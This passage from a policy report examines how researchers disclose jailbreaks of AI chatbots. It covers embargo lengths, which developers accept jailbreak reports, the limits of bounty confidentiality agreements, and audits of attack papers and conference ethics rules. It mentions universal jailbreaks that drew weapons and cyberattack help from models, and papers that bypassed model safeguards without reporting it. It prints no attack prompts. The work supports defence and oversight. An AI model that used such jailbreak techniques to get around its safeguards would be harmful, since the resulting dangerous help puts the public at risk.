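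The policy exists partly because of the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI systems. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in those evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits version 1 of the standard, updated in December 2025, to Stosz and colleagues at the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce as a founding member of the Forum, along with METR, RAND, SecureBio and others, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

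Transluce is therefore following a rule that its own association wrote. This is a weaker check than an outside regulator, but because the policy is published, a developer or critic can point out when Transluce departs from it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the standard was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems. It doesn't bind a university team or a hobbyist outside the Forum.

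### What goes in the report

A developer needs to be able to reproduce a flaw to repair it. Transluce tries to supply specific, representative examples, and it may give the developer more detail than it gives the public. The university team would send the model version, the dates, the prompts, the success rate over a stated number of attempts, and its definition of success. It should also propose how low the success rate must fall for the flaw to count as fixed. If the two sides don't discuss this until the embargo is nearly over, the developer will be tempted to accept whatever rate it has reached, and the team will be tempted to reject it.

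Transluce sometimes withholds some evidence even from the developer, such as a subset of the attack prompts. This makes the repair easier to check, though it sounds uncooperative. Suppose the team has 200 working prompts and sends the developer 160 of them, chosen at random. A month later, all 160 fail. If 30 of the other 40 still work, the developer has blocked the wording it was shown and left the weakness mostly intact. If only one still works, the fix probably covers more than the examples the developer received. The team could not tell these outcomes apart if it had sent all 200 prompts.

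The harmful answers need more care than the prompts. When Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, he sent screenshots with the evidence redacted. A developer needs to see that its model complied, and how fully, but emailing weapon instructions risks exposing them.

In March 2025 Longpre and colleagues, some of whom had earlier asked AI companies for safe harbours, proposed making flaw reports routine. Stanford HAI describes the team as computer scientists and policy experts from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* covers flaws in general-purpose AI systems, including many that a security department would not recognise as bugs. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises the paper's recommendations. Every provider would run a flaw reporting programme, with a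 published disclosure policy and an interface where outsiders could submit reports, anonymously if they wished. Providers would also commit to not taking legal action.

Anonymity matters more for jailbreak reports than for most software bug reports, because finding a jailbreak usually breaks the company's usage policy. A student could report one anonymously without risking an account they need for the rest of their degree. But the developer has less reason to trust an anonymous reporter to keep quiet during an embargo. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee concluded that software's disclosure process needed adapting to machine learning, where people reported harms in a largely ad hoc way.

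### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

The team now needs somewhere to send its report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the options in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. They are also campaigning for better reporting channels, so they have a reason to emphasize the problems with existing ones. The table shows the options as they describe them.

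| Company | Route for jailbreaks | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement; the grading criteria are unseen |
| Anthropic (weapons) | Bounty programme covering the same subjects | The same |
| Anthropic (cyber) | Unpaid programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement |
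| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools inside the product | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None identified | Outside the scope of vulnerability disclosure |

The companies' general security pages don't offer the team an obvious alternative. OpenAI invites people to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers the security of the company's systems and its users' data. Thinking Machines Lab, a newer developer, is more explicit. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems. A jailbreak that produces a dangerous answer normally compromises none of these,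 because no data leaks and nothing stops working.

Researchers have lost time reporting flaws that bounty programmes don't cover. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach reported a universal jailbreak to the developers of several leading models and called the response "underwhelming". Futurism reports that some companies never replied and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). It prefers to collect complaints through the product. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) make a similar point in the title of their study of AI vendors' policies, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*. A bug bounty pays for a defect that an engineer can fix, and there may be no such defect if a model can be misused because it is good at following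 instructions. A company that paid for every prompt that produced a rude answer would also receive thousands of near-duplicates.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, though it also blocked some harmless requests. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, that is a reason against paying for each jailbreak or promising a fix by a certain date, not against accepting a detailed report of a jailbreak that works across many dangerous subjects. A slow repair needs that evidence as much as a quick one does. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but could not explain how they had obtained it.

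OpenAI gives a different reason for being selective. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI says it focuses on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and worries less about those that work for a single task. It argues that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so someone who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would face rapidly increasing effort and worse results. This is a sensible way to set priorities, and it also gives priority to the university team's jailbreak, which works across many requests. The approach would be less reassuring in a field where one correct answer could enable most of the harm.

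The survey's most hopeful example is the cyber programme Anthropic set up after the suspension of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened this channel, while keeping its weapons programme closed, because of government pressure and not because the risks differ. The risks do differ somewhat. Defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak reveals, but there is no equivalent patch for a person exposed to a nerve agent. That justifies stricter secrecy about what a jailbroken model wrote, but it doesn't explain why researchers under the weapons programme may never mention that the jailbreak existed.

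### What the confidentiality agreements forbid

If the team's jailbreak also produces help with weapons, the only formal routes for reporting it are Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes, and both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants need the company's permission before they tell anyone outside the programme about a jailbreak. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither restriction ends when the company fixes the flaw.

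A company that pays for dangerous findings can reasonably ask for control over them, because a participant who posted a working prompt the day after submitting it could help somebody do serious harm. But an embargo of a few months would deal with that danger. A permanent embargo also stops participants from disclosing that a safeguard failed, how long the company took to respond, and whether the repair worked. This information would not help an attacker much once the flaw was fixed.

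The agreements are especially awkward for the team because its jailbreak works on three companies' chatbots. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it isn't clear whether a participant in one company's programme may tell the other two. A promise meant to contain the attack could therefore leave the other companies' models open to it. The team should settle this before signing anything, or report to all three companies before joining any programme.

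Some researchers stay away from such programmes. Users of the forum Hacker News mostly criticised OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, objecting that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their work and that everyone else had no responsible way to report anything. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A few critical comments are not enough to estimate how many capable testers a programme loses, but those most likely to leave are the ones who can post their findings on social media instead.

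Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but narrow them. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed period. They could also notify governments and other affected developers at any time. Under these terms, the companies would keep most of their protection against misuse but lose control over the release of bad news about their systems.

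Independent evaluators face a milder form of the problem. Developers sometimes give them access that the public doesn't have, but attach conditions. Transluce warns in its policy that such agreements may prevent it from following its usual practice, in which case it will try to keep to the spirit of the policy. The public may therefore be least certain to hear the results of the evaluations with the best access. An evaluator can reduce the problem by negotiating the right to publish before it starts, when it can still decline the work.

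### How long to wait

Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after notifying the developer of a security vulnerability in a publicly available system before publishing it. It will extend the period only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. The developer can't delay publication alone, which preserves the threat of publication that Schneier thought the arrangement depended on.

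A sixty-day limit falls between CERT/CC's original 45 days and the 90 that Project Zero allows. Companies can update hosted chatbots quickly, which supports a shorter embargo than for software flaws, but they need time to check that a tighter filter doesn't block too many legitimate users. Sixty days is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has measured how long these repairs usually take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want somebody to publish the time to fix for each model, which would give evaluators a better basis than software precedents.

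The time limit applies only to systems that the public can already use. If an evaluator finds a flaw before release, nobody outside is exposed yet, and the developer can delay the launch. But the developer may launch anyway, so an evaluator would do well to agree beforehand that the time limit will start no later than the day of release.

Some finders of software flaws decide how long to wait before publishing based on the flaw's severity. The *CNA Disclosure Policy* of AISLE, a security company, allows 90 days for flaws of medium severity and up to 120 for minor ones. Applying this to jailbreaks would be difficult while developers and finders still disagree about how severe they are. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a given finding. A finder whose deadline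 depends on severity would have to settle that dispute before knowing when the embargo ended. A single limit for all serious flaws avoids this problem.

### When nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the chemical weapon report mentioned above, about a universal jailbreak, to the address xAI gives for problems with its models. He received an automated reply. The following August, he said he had received nothing else.

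Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain such silences. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. AI companies do think about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of an American bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then retreated after a public backlash. But none of this shows why xAI failed to reply to one email, since an overworked safety team or a badly monitored inbox could also explain it.

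When a vendor doesn't respond, the finder has to act without knowing why. AISLE's procedure for software flaws gives a vendor 14 days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give a substantive reply. If the vendor misses either deadline, AISLE tries another route, such as CERT/CC, a national response team or the product's public issue tracker, and records the date of each attempt. It then publishes the flaw at the end of the normal period, or sooner if the public is at immediate risk. The company says it won't withhold a flaw indefinitely to protect a vendor that refuses to cooperate.

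Most of this also applies to jailbreaks. The university team could write to the safety address, try a second contact after two weeks, and bring in CERT/CC or a government institute after a month. It should avoid the public issue tracker, because a detailed post there would publish the jailbreak. Personal contacts often matter more than official addresses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they had to approach people on the relevant teams directly to get attention, which is hard for a student who knows nobody at the company.

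When the period ends, the team's next step depends on who would be hurt. An unanswered report about a software flaw is a good reason to publish the details, because users can protect themselves by switching the product off, but the likely victims of a jailbreak don't have that option. The team could fairly announce that the chatbot's safeguards failed, when it reported the failure, and that the company never replied. That puts pressure on the company without giving anyone the prompts.

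Transluce reserves the right to skip advance notice for developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. If the survey is right, a strict reading of the first condition could deny several of the largest developers advance notice of jailbreaks. The exception makes sense as protection for evaluators who might otherwise be sued or silenced, but not as punishment for developers, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from an unrepaired flaw. Transluce keeps a separate exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, which should still apply when a developer has forfeited advance notice.

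Companies may soon find it harder to go without a channel for reporting flaws. A new European standard for AI security, ETSI EN 304 223, requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. The standard isn't law, but HackerOne, which sells disclosure services, expects it to influence regulators and buyers. A company could perhaps meet the standard with a policy that excludes jailbreaks, as several existing policies do.

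### When several companies are affected

The team's jailbreak works on three chatbots, so three companies need to know. Transluce may notify other developers, and the platforms that host their models, when it reasonably believes a vulnerability will transfer, but it doesn't promise to. There is a case for caution because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the team may have tested the jailbreak properly on only one model.

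Deciding when to publish is harder. Suppose two of the three companies fix the flaw within ten days and the third asks for three months. Publishing on day ten exposes people to misuse of the third company's chatbot, but waiting lets the slowest company decide when everybody hears about the flaw. A fixed deadline for all three would resolve this, as long as the companies knew about it from the start. The team could also publish in two stages, naming the class of weakness on day 60 and keeping the prompts private until none of the chatbots is vulnerable to them.

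CERT/CC already coordinates this sort of case for software. In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's process. With FLARE-AI, the university team would write one report instead of three, and a company might find it harder to ignore CERT/CC than a group of students. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on AI companies' willingness to take part. CERT/CC can pass on a report to a company that considers jailbreaks out of scope, but it can't make that company fix anything.

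Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a dedicated, independent clearing house where researchers could submit jailbreaks all year round, after identity checks. It would grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, with outside specialists judging whether the model's output was really dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish with credit, pay them from a fund that developers supply, and release statistics on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

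This would remove several of the obstacles the team has met. The team would deal with one address, one confidentiality agreement and one deadline, and no developer would assess its own failures. The statistics might be the most valuable part, because outsiders currently can't easily tell a company that repairs jailbreaks in a week from one that takes a year.

The proposal also creates risks. An organisation that held working jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target for spies and criminals, and a single theft would release all the jailbreaks. It could limit the damage by deleting prompts after a fix, but then it could not test later models for the same weakness. If the developers pay for the bounties, they could threaten to withdraw over grades they dislike, so the fund would need multi-year commitments. Identity checks would turn away some of the pseudonymous hobbyists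 who find many jailbreaks.

The Frontier Model Forum already has an information-sharing agreement among its members, which may be enough to start with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the member companies to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. That would spread fixes among competitors without a new institution, though outside researchers would still need at least one member to accept their report.

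### Announcing a result and keeping the method

Once the embargo ends, Transluce generally discloses the vulnerability publicly but may leave out details that would mainly benefit malicious actors, especially when the model is open-weight or can't feasibly be patched. Two 2026 announcements from very different publishers went further and kept the whole method private.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model acted on its own, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to reduce its performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but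 the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

OpenAI, whose safeguards had failed, published this itself. UK AISI's blog has posts on the cyber abilities of GPT-5.5 and on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations, but no separate post on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, so readers depend on OpenAI for the wording. OpenAI also describes the card's safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details it left out of the summary because attackers might use them.

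Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, usually publishes jailbreaks openly, but on 24 July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld it. Such a change could mean that the finder thinks the method is unusually dangerous, or it could be a way to get attention for a method that works less well than claimed. An outsider can't tell which from the announcement alone.

Critics object that nobody can check a claim whose evidence is secret. This objection is serious because scoring programs often count worthless answers as successes, and teams define "universal" differently. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues generally that evaluators should explain why an evaluation exists, what it is meant to reveal and which contexts the results apply to, so that readers can judge whether the method suited the purpose. A report that says only that a model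 has been jailbroken includes none of this information.

An independent attempt to repeat the result may not settle the matter either. FAR.AI's automated search and its expert both failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute had found one in every round. The two results are compatible because the institute tested before launch, OpenAI then blocked the attacks it had been told about, and FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. A reader who knew only of FAR.AI's failure might have concluded that the institute was exaggerating.

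The institute's claim is credible mainly because OpenAI confirmed it. A developer has little to gain by inventing a failure of its own product, so OpenAI's statement that it reproduced the attacks is better evidence than a longer description from the institute. The statement is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI benefits if people believe they did. When the institute found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, it could not verify the final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A second statement from the institute, after a retest, would be more useful to the public than any further detail about the attack.

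A pseudonymous finder can get the same kind of support, most simply by giving the method to the developer and asking it to confirm the result. If the developer refuses, a government institute or a research group can run the test. The finder can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it. Anyone who later sees the prompts can recompute the code and confirm that the finder had them when the fingerprint was published. This protects the finder's credit for the discovery, but it can't show that the prompts worked.

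Some figures are informative without being dangerous. Davies, of the UK institute, reports how long testers needed to get past safeguards, for instance about five hours for those on biological misuse and ten minutes for those on other harmful content. Other teams can compare their own times with these, even if they use different methods. An announcement could also give the number of requests tried, the share that succeeded and who judged the answers. If whoever found the flaw won't publish even this much, readers have little reason to rely on the claim.

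How much checking a claim needs depends on what people will do with it. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff can act on OpenAI's admission without seeing a prompt. A regulator considering withdrawing a model needs somebody independent to have run the attack, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. The developer needs the method to repair the flaw. If the finder sends it to the developer but withholds it from the public, the developer has time to make the repair before others learn the method. If the finder tells neither, the announcement encourages other people to look for the same jailbreak while the developer doesn't know what to fix.

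## What research papers and conferences do in practice

Two recent audits counted how many papers include a statement that their authors warned a developer before publishing, and how many show other signs that their authors tried to prevent misuse. One audit covers papers about attacks on language models, and the other covers papers about AI agents that break into computers.

### Papers on attacking language models

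In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive for "security" along with terms for specific attacks, such as adversarial inputs and backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model). Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024.

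For each paper, the researchers recorded whether its main contribution was an attack, a defence or both, and whether it discussed ethics, mentioned misuse, reported coordinated disclosure and released its code. They first read the parts of the paper where such remarks usually appear, then searched the whole text for words such as "disclose" and "contact". They also followed links to code and didn't count a broken link or an empty repository as a release.

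Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. Thirty-seven per cent mentioned misuse, and none stated that the authors had told a developer about a flaw before publishing. Thirty-six per cent provided no usable code.

The papers also differed on which harms to minimise. Misuse came up most often in papers on backdoors and least often in papers on adversarial inputs. Several papers on defences claimed to carry no risk, while another acknowledged that attackers could study its defence to evade it. Lent and colleagues also found some good practice. For example, one team planted fake private records in its training data so that its attack would not expose real people, and another avoided attacking systems in public use.

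The absence of any reported disclosure is less serious than it looks. Many of the papers attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, which left nobody to warn, or older models such as Google's BERT that anyone can download. But companies still distribute the older models, and some papers tested OpenAI's models without making clear whether OpenAI knew about the results. The sample also excludes preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where many attack methods appear, so it provides little evidence about some widely read jailbreak papers.

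Lent and colleagues call for "white hat NLP", after the term for hackers who work with the owners of the systems they test. They want researchers to plan from the start how to minimise harm, and also to consider the harm of not doing a study. They say researchers should contact affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did so. They also say researchers should release proof-of-concept code where appropriate, or explain why they haven't.

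Their other recommendation is to study more languages. English appears in 97 per cent of the papers, but attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language with little training data. The two fields' customs conflict here. Security researchers don't usually ask permission to test software on their own machines, but many NLP researchers think a small language community should consent before outsiders experiment with its language. Waiting for consent respects the community, though it may leave its speakers exposed for longer.

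### Papers on agents that attack computers

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce AI agents for penetration testing. They found 35 in a database of published research and added 19 preprints that cite two early papers in the field. They scored each paper on eleven dimensions, all based on the *Menlo* principles and the ethics rules of security conferences except one on future models, which they added themselves.

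| Dimension | What the auditors looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | A separate section, or remarks elsewhere | 37% had a section; 31% had scattered remarks |
| Stakeholders | Who is affected, and who benefits | 56% named at least two groups; 44% named one |
| Trade-offs | Good and bad effects | 44% gave both; 7% weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual use | Any mention of misuse | 57% |
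| Future models | How better models would change the agent's effects | 17% discussed this; 4% mentioned more abuse |
| Research integrity | Protection for the experiment and its immediate target | 91% |
| Ethics review | Review of studies involving people or outside systems | 1 of 10 relevant papers mentioned any |
| Coordinated disclosure | Reports of new software flaws | The only relevant paper made one |
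| Safeguard bypasses | Reports to the model's provider | 17% bypassed safeguards; none reported it |
| Release | Access to code and prompts | 39% released code; 11% printed offensive prompts without the full code; 7% withheld or restricted code for security reasons; 43% said nothing |
| Advice to defenders | Ways to resist the agent | 31% gave some; 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers |

The study's main finding is that 57 per cent of papers recognise dual use but only 15 per cent (eight papers) report a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted as concrete if the authors reported a flaw or bypass to whoever was responsible for it, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general advice as well, such as keeping systems patched, raises the figure to 33 per cent.

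Ninety-one per cent of the papers describe precautions such as running the agent in an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These keep the agent from damaging other people's computers during the study, but anyone who downloads the code can remove them.

The audit's most relevant finding for AI manipulation is that in nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to get its help with the attack, and none of the nine mentions telling the provider. Happe and Cito, whose own first study of the subject is one of the nine, think researchers have come to see these bypasses as a by-product of the work rather than as findings. Researchers may also have had nowhere suitable to send a report, since few companies have a route for reporting jailbreaks. However, three other papers in the audit do mention contacting a provider about dangerous abilities.

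An audit of papers can miss precautions that researchers took. A team may have reported a bypass without saying so in its paper, and some of the teams behind the 43 per cent of papers that didn't mention releasing code may have withheld it deliberately. Happe and Cito calculated a generous upper limit by counting all those silences as precautions, along with general advice, and found that 70 per cent of the papers would then qualify. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 15 to 70 per cent, but readers can verify only the lower figure.

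The audit is also weaker evidence about jailbreak research than its figures might suggest. Most of these agents attack computers, not models, and they mostly automate known techniques, so the researchers rarely had a new software flaw to report. Researchers whose main result is a jailbreak are more likely to think of telling the developer.

### What security conferences require

Four conferences publish much of the leading work in computer security: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The table follows Happe and Cito's comparison of the conferences' rules for 2026. "Conditional" covers rules that apply only to certain papers and rules that encourage something without requiring it.

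| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | None | Conditional | None |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | None | Conditional | None |
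| Ethics board review | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

All four reserve the right to reject a paper that doesn't comply. CCS refers authors to USENIX for the details, so the USENIX rules influence more than one conference.

USENIX requires an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". Authors must consider everyone the research or its publication might affect, including themselves. They must describe the harms they reduced and those that remain, and explain separately why they did the research and why they decided to publish it. Following a procedure from an earlier paper is not a sufficient reason, and neither is approval from a university ethics board. Authors may use another method of analysis if they justify it. These rules are stricter than in 2025, when USENIX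 did not require authors to follow its guidelines precisely.

The disclosure rule affects authors' conduct most directly. USENIX expects researchers to tell the responsible party about a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they have convincing reasons to wait. It may reject a paper whose authors did not do this before submitting. In its call for papers, USENIX doesn't specify whether every jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, but it lists jailbreaks among the attacks it wants papers about, so authors would be unwise to assume the rule doesn't cover jailbreaks.

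### AI conferences and the Partnership on AI

The main AI conferences have put more emphasis on social consequences and documentation. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the good and bad social effects of their work. By 2025 it instead used a checklist with questions about access to code and safeguards for releasing high-risk models or data. ICML, another machine-learning conference, asked for an impact statement in 2025 but supplied a stock sentence for papers with no unusual consequences. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which published many of the papers in Lent and colleagues' sample, used a checklist with questions about risks and made a separate ethics section optional. Authors could complete any of these forms without saying whether they had warned a developer.

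The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups, tried to develop shared customs for publishing risky AI research. It made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In its accompanying guidance, openness is a matter of degree. Researchers can delay a release until protections exist, release the work in stages, or announce a date in advance so that others can prepare. They can also wait for a particular event, such as a rival group preparing to publish, or give the material only to people who request access and pass a check.

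The Partnership also considered who should assess the risks. Researchers know their own methods but are seldom trained to predict social effects, so the Partnership suggested a pool of outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. It also asked whether publishing a discussion of possible harms might give criminals ideas, and whether authors should submit that discussion privately. This is a practical concern for jailbreak papers, because an ethics statement that describes the most dangerous use in detail could itself create an attention hazard.

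Some of these ideas now appear in practice, but it is hard to credit the Partnership with them. FAR.AI gave companies a fuller report than it gave the public, and Owiredu-Ashley offered his prompts to researchers who asked. These two cases don't show a general change, since only four of the 54 papers on attacking agents restricted access for security reasons. USENIX now asks authors to consider the effects of publication, as the Partnership wanted, but it refers them to the *Menlo Report* and the paper by Kohno and colleagues on trolley problems rather than to the Partnership's work.

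The Partnership's call for coordination has had the least visible effect. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior and the other half mostly doctoral students. One had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences changed their guidelines from year to year.

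### Why the two communities differ

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 1,154 papers that the four security conferences published in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, or 73 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of the NLP papers. These figures don't support the conclusion that security researchers take ethics seriously and AI researchers don't, although 257 of the security papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities and none of the NLP papers did.

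Many of the security papers contain proofs or designs for new systems and have no flaw to report, whereas Lent and colleagues chose NLP papers about attacks and defences. The NLP sample should therefore have contained a larger share of papers with something to disclose, which makes the difference in disclosure more striking. Security researchers seem to have a habit, which NLP researchers lack, of reporting flaws, even though they don't write about ethics more often.

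Lent and colleagues trace the difference partly to the problems each field has faced. Security researchers have long had to think about criminals, and they can gain prestige and sometimes money by reporting a flaw. Ethical debate in NLP has focused more on fair pay for data labelers and social bias in models. NLP researchers are also under pressure to test many models and languages. They can automate the extra experiments, but would still need to talk carefully with each developer themselves.

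### When reproducibility conflicts with restraint

The two audits judge the release of attack code in opposite ways. Lent and colleagues fault the 36 per cent of papers without usable code, because defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild a method from its description. Happe and Cito treat unrestricted release as the least protective option.

Both views are defensible, depending on what the code does. Authors who release code usually seem to know that it could be misused. Seventy per cent of the papers that released code or offensive prompts recognised dual use, compared with 44 per cent of the others.

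Conference rules encourage release. USENIX requires a second appendix, "Open Science", that lists everything reviewers need to evaluate the paper and where to find it. In 2026 authors must share these artefacts when they submit, and reviewers use them to assess the paper. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX can immediately reject a paper, even after conditional acceptance, if the authors don't share their artefacts publicly and permanently.

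The 2026 call for papers makes an exception for authors who explain why they are withholding an artefact. One accepted reason is to keep criminals from using an attack before defences are in place, and a jailbreak study could easily qualify. But that reason concerns the period before a defence exists, so it fits less well when nobody expects a complete one. Withholding prompts also gives reviewers less evidence, so sceptical ones may trust the results less.

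If authors share an artefact at submission, USENIX accepts the paper only on the condition that the artefact stays publicly available. A team that posts its prompts at an anonymous link for reviewers may therefore commit itself to publishing them without realising it. Such a team should ask the conference chairs about confidential access before submitting.

USENIX also lets authors delay publication of an accepted paper until the conference opens. Papers from the first round of 2026, whose final versions were due in mid-January, could be held back for up to seven months. That is long enough for most embargoes, but it doesn't help if the weakness still exists when the conference opens in August.

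The Partnership on AI anticipated much of this conflict in its imagined cases. In one, a team withholds its training data as a precaution, and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require all data to be public. In another, a researcher who keeps a discovery secret loses the credit for it. The Partnership also warned that a company could claim to be acting responsibly when it was really protecting its intellectual property. That is a good reason to make authors explain what they withhold, but they should also have to explain what they release, because otherwise publishing everything is the easier choice.

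### Whether mandatory sections change decisions

USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that the rule surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of more than 20 per cent in the first round, mainly because of missing sections. The rejections show that the conference enforced the rule, but not that the studies were unethical.

More than half of the researchers interviewed said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX than for any other conference and now used that analysis as a starting point for new papers. An interviewee pointed out that the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work, and a voluntary section would not reach them.

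Others simply complied with the form. Two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common either response is, and people who agree to discuss ethics probably care about it more than most.

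Conferences usually assess a study after the researchers have finished it, which limits what an ethics section can do. At three of the four conferences, reviewers can refer a paper to a research ethics committee, which questions the authors and advises the chairs, who make the final decision. This process can stop a paper from appearing at the conference, but it can't undo harm to a participant. Several junior researchers wanted advice earlier. Two senior researchers said a service offering this once existed but closed because few people used it.

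Publication decisions are easier to influence, because authors have not made them yet when they submit. Happe and Cito expect the new rules to change little, since authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. They want conferences to ask specifically about release conditions and advice to defenders. Their data give some support to this view. Of the papers that recognised dual use, 23 per cent included a concrete mitigation, compared with 4 per cent of the others, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

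Nobody has yet compared authors' conduct before and after the rules changed. Until someone does, requiring authors to warn developers before submission looks more promising than requiring them to write about ethics. The warning has a deadline, it comes while it can still protect people, and a language model can't do it for them.

### A specimen ethics statement

Authors who need examples to follow can use the two that USENIX links from its call for papers. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) also uses several papers from its authors' own laboratory to show how to identify the people a study affects. The statement below is for the imagined university team, and all its details are invented. It would fit within USENIX's one-page limit.

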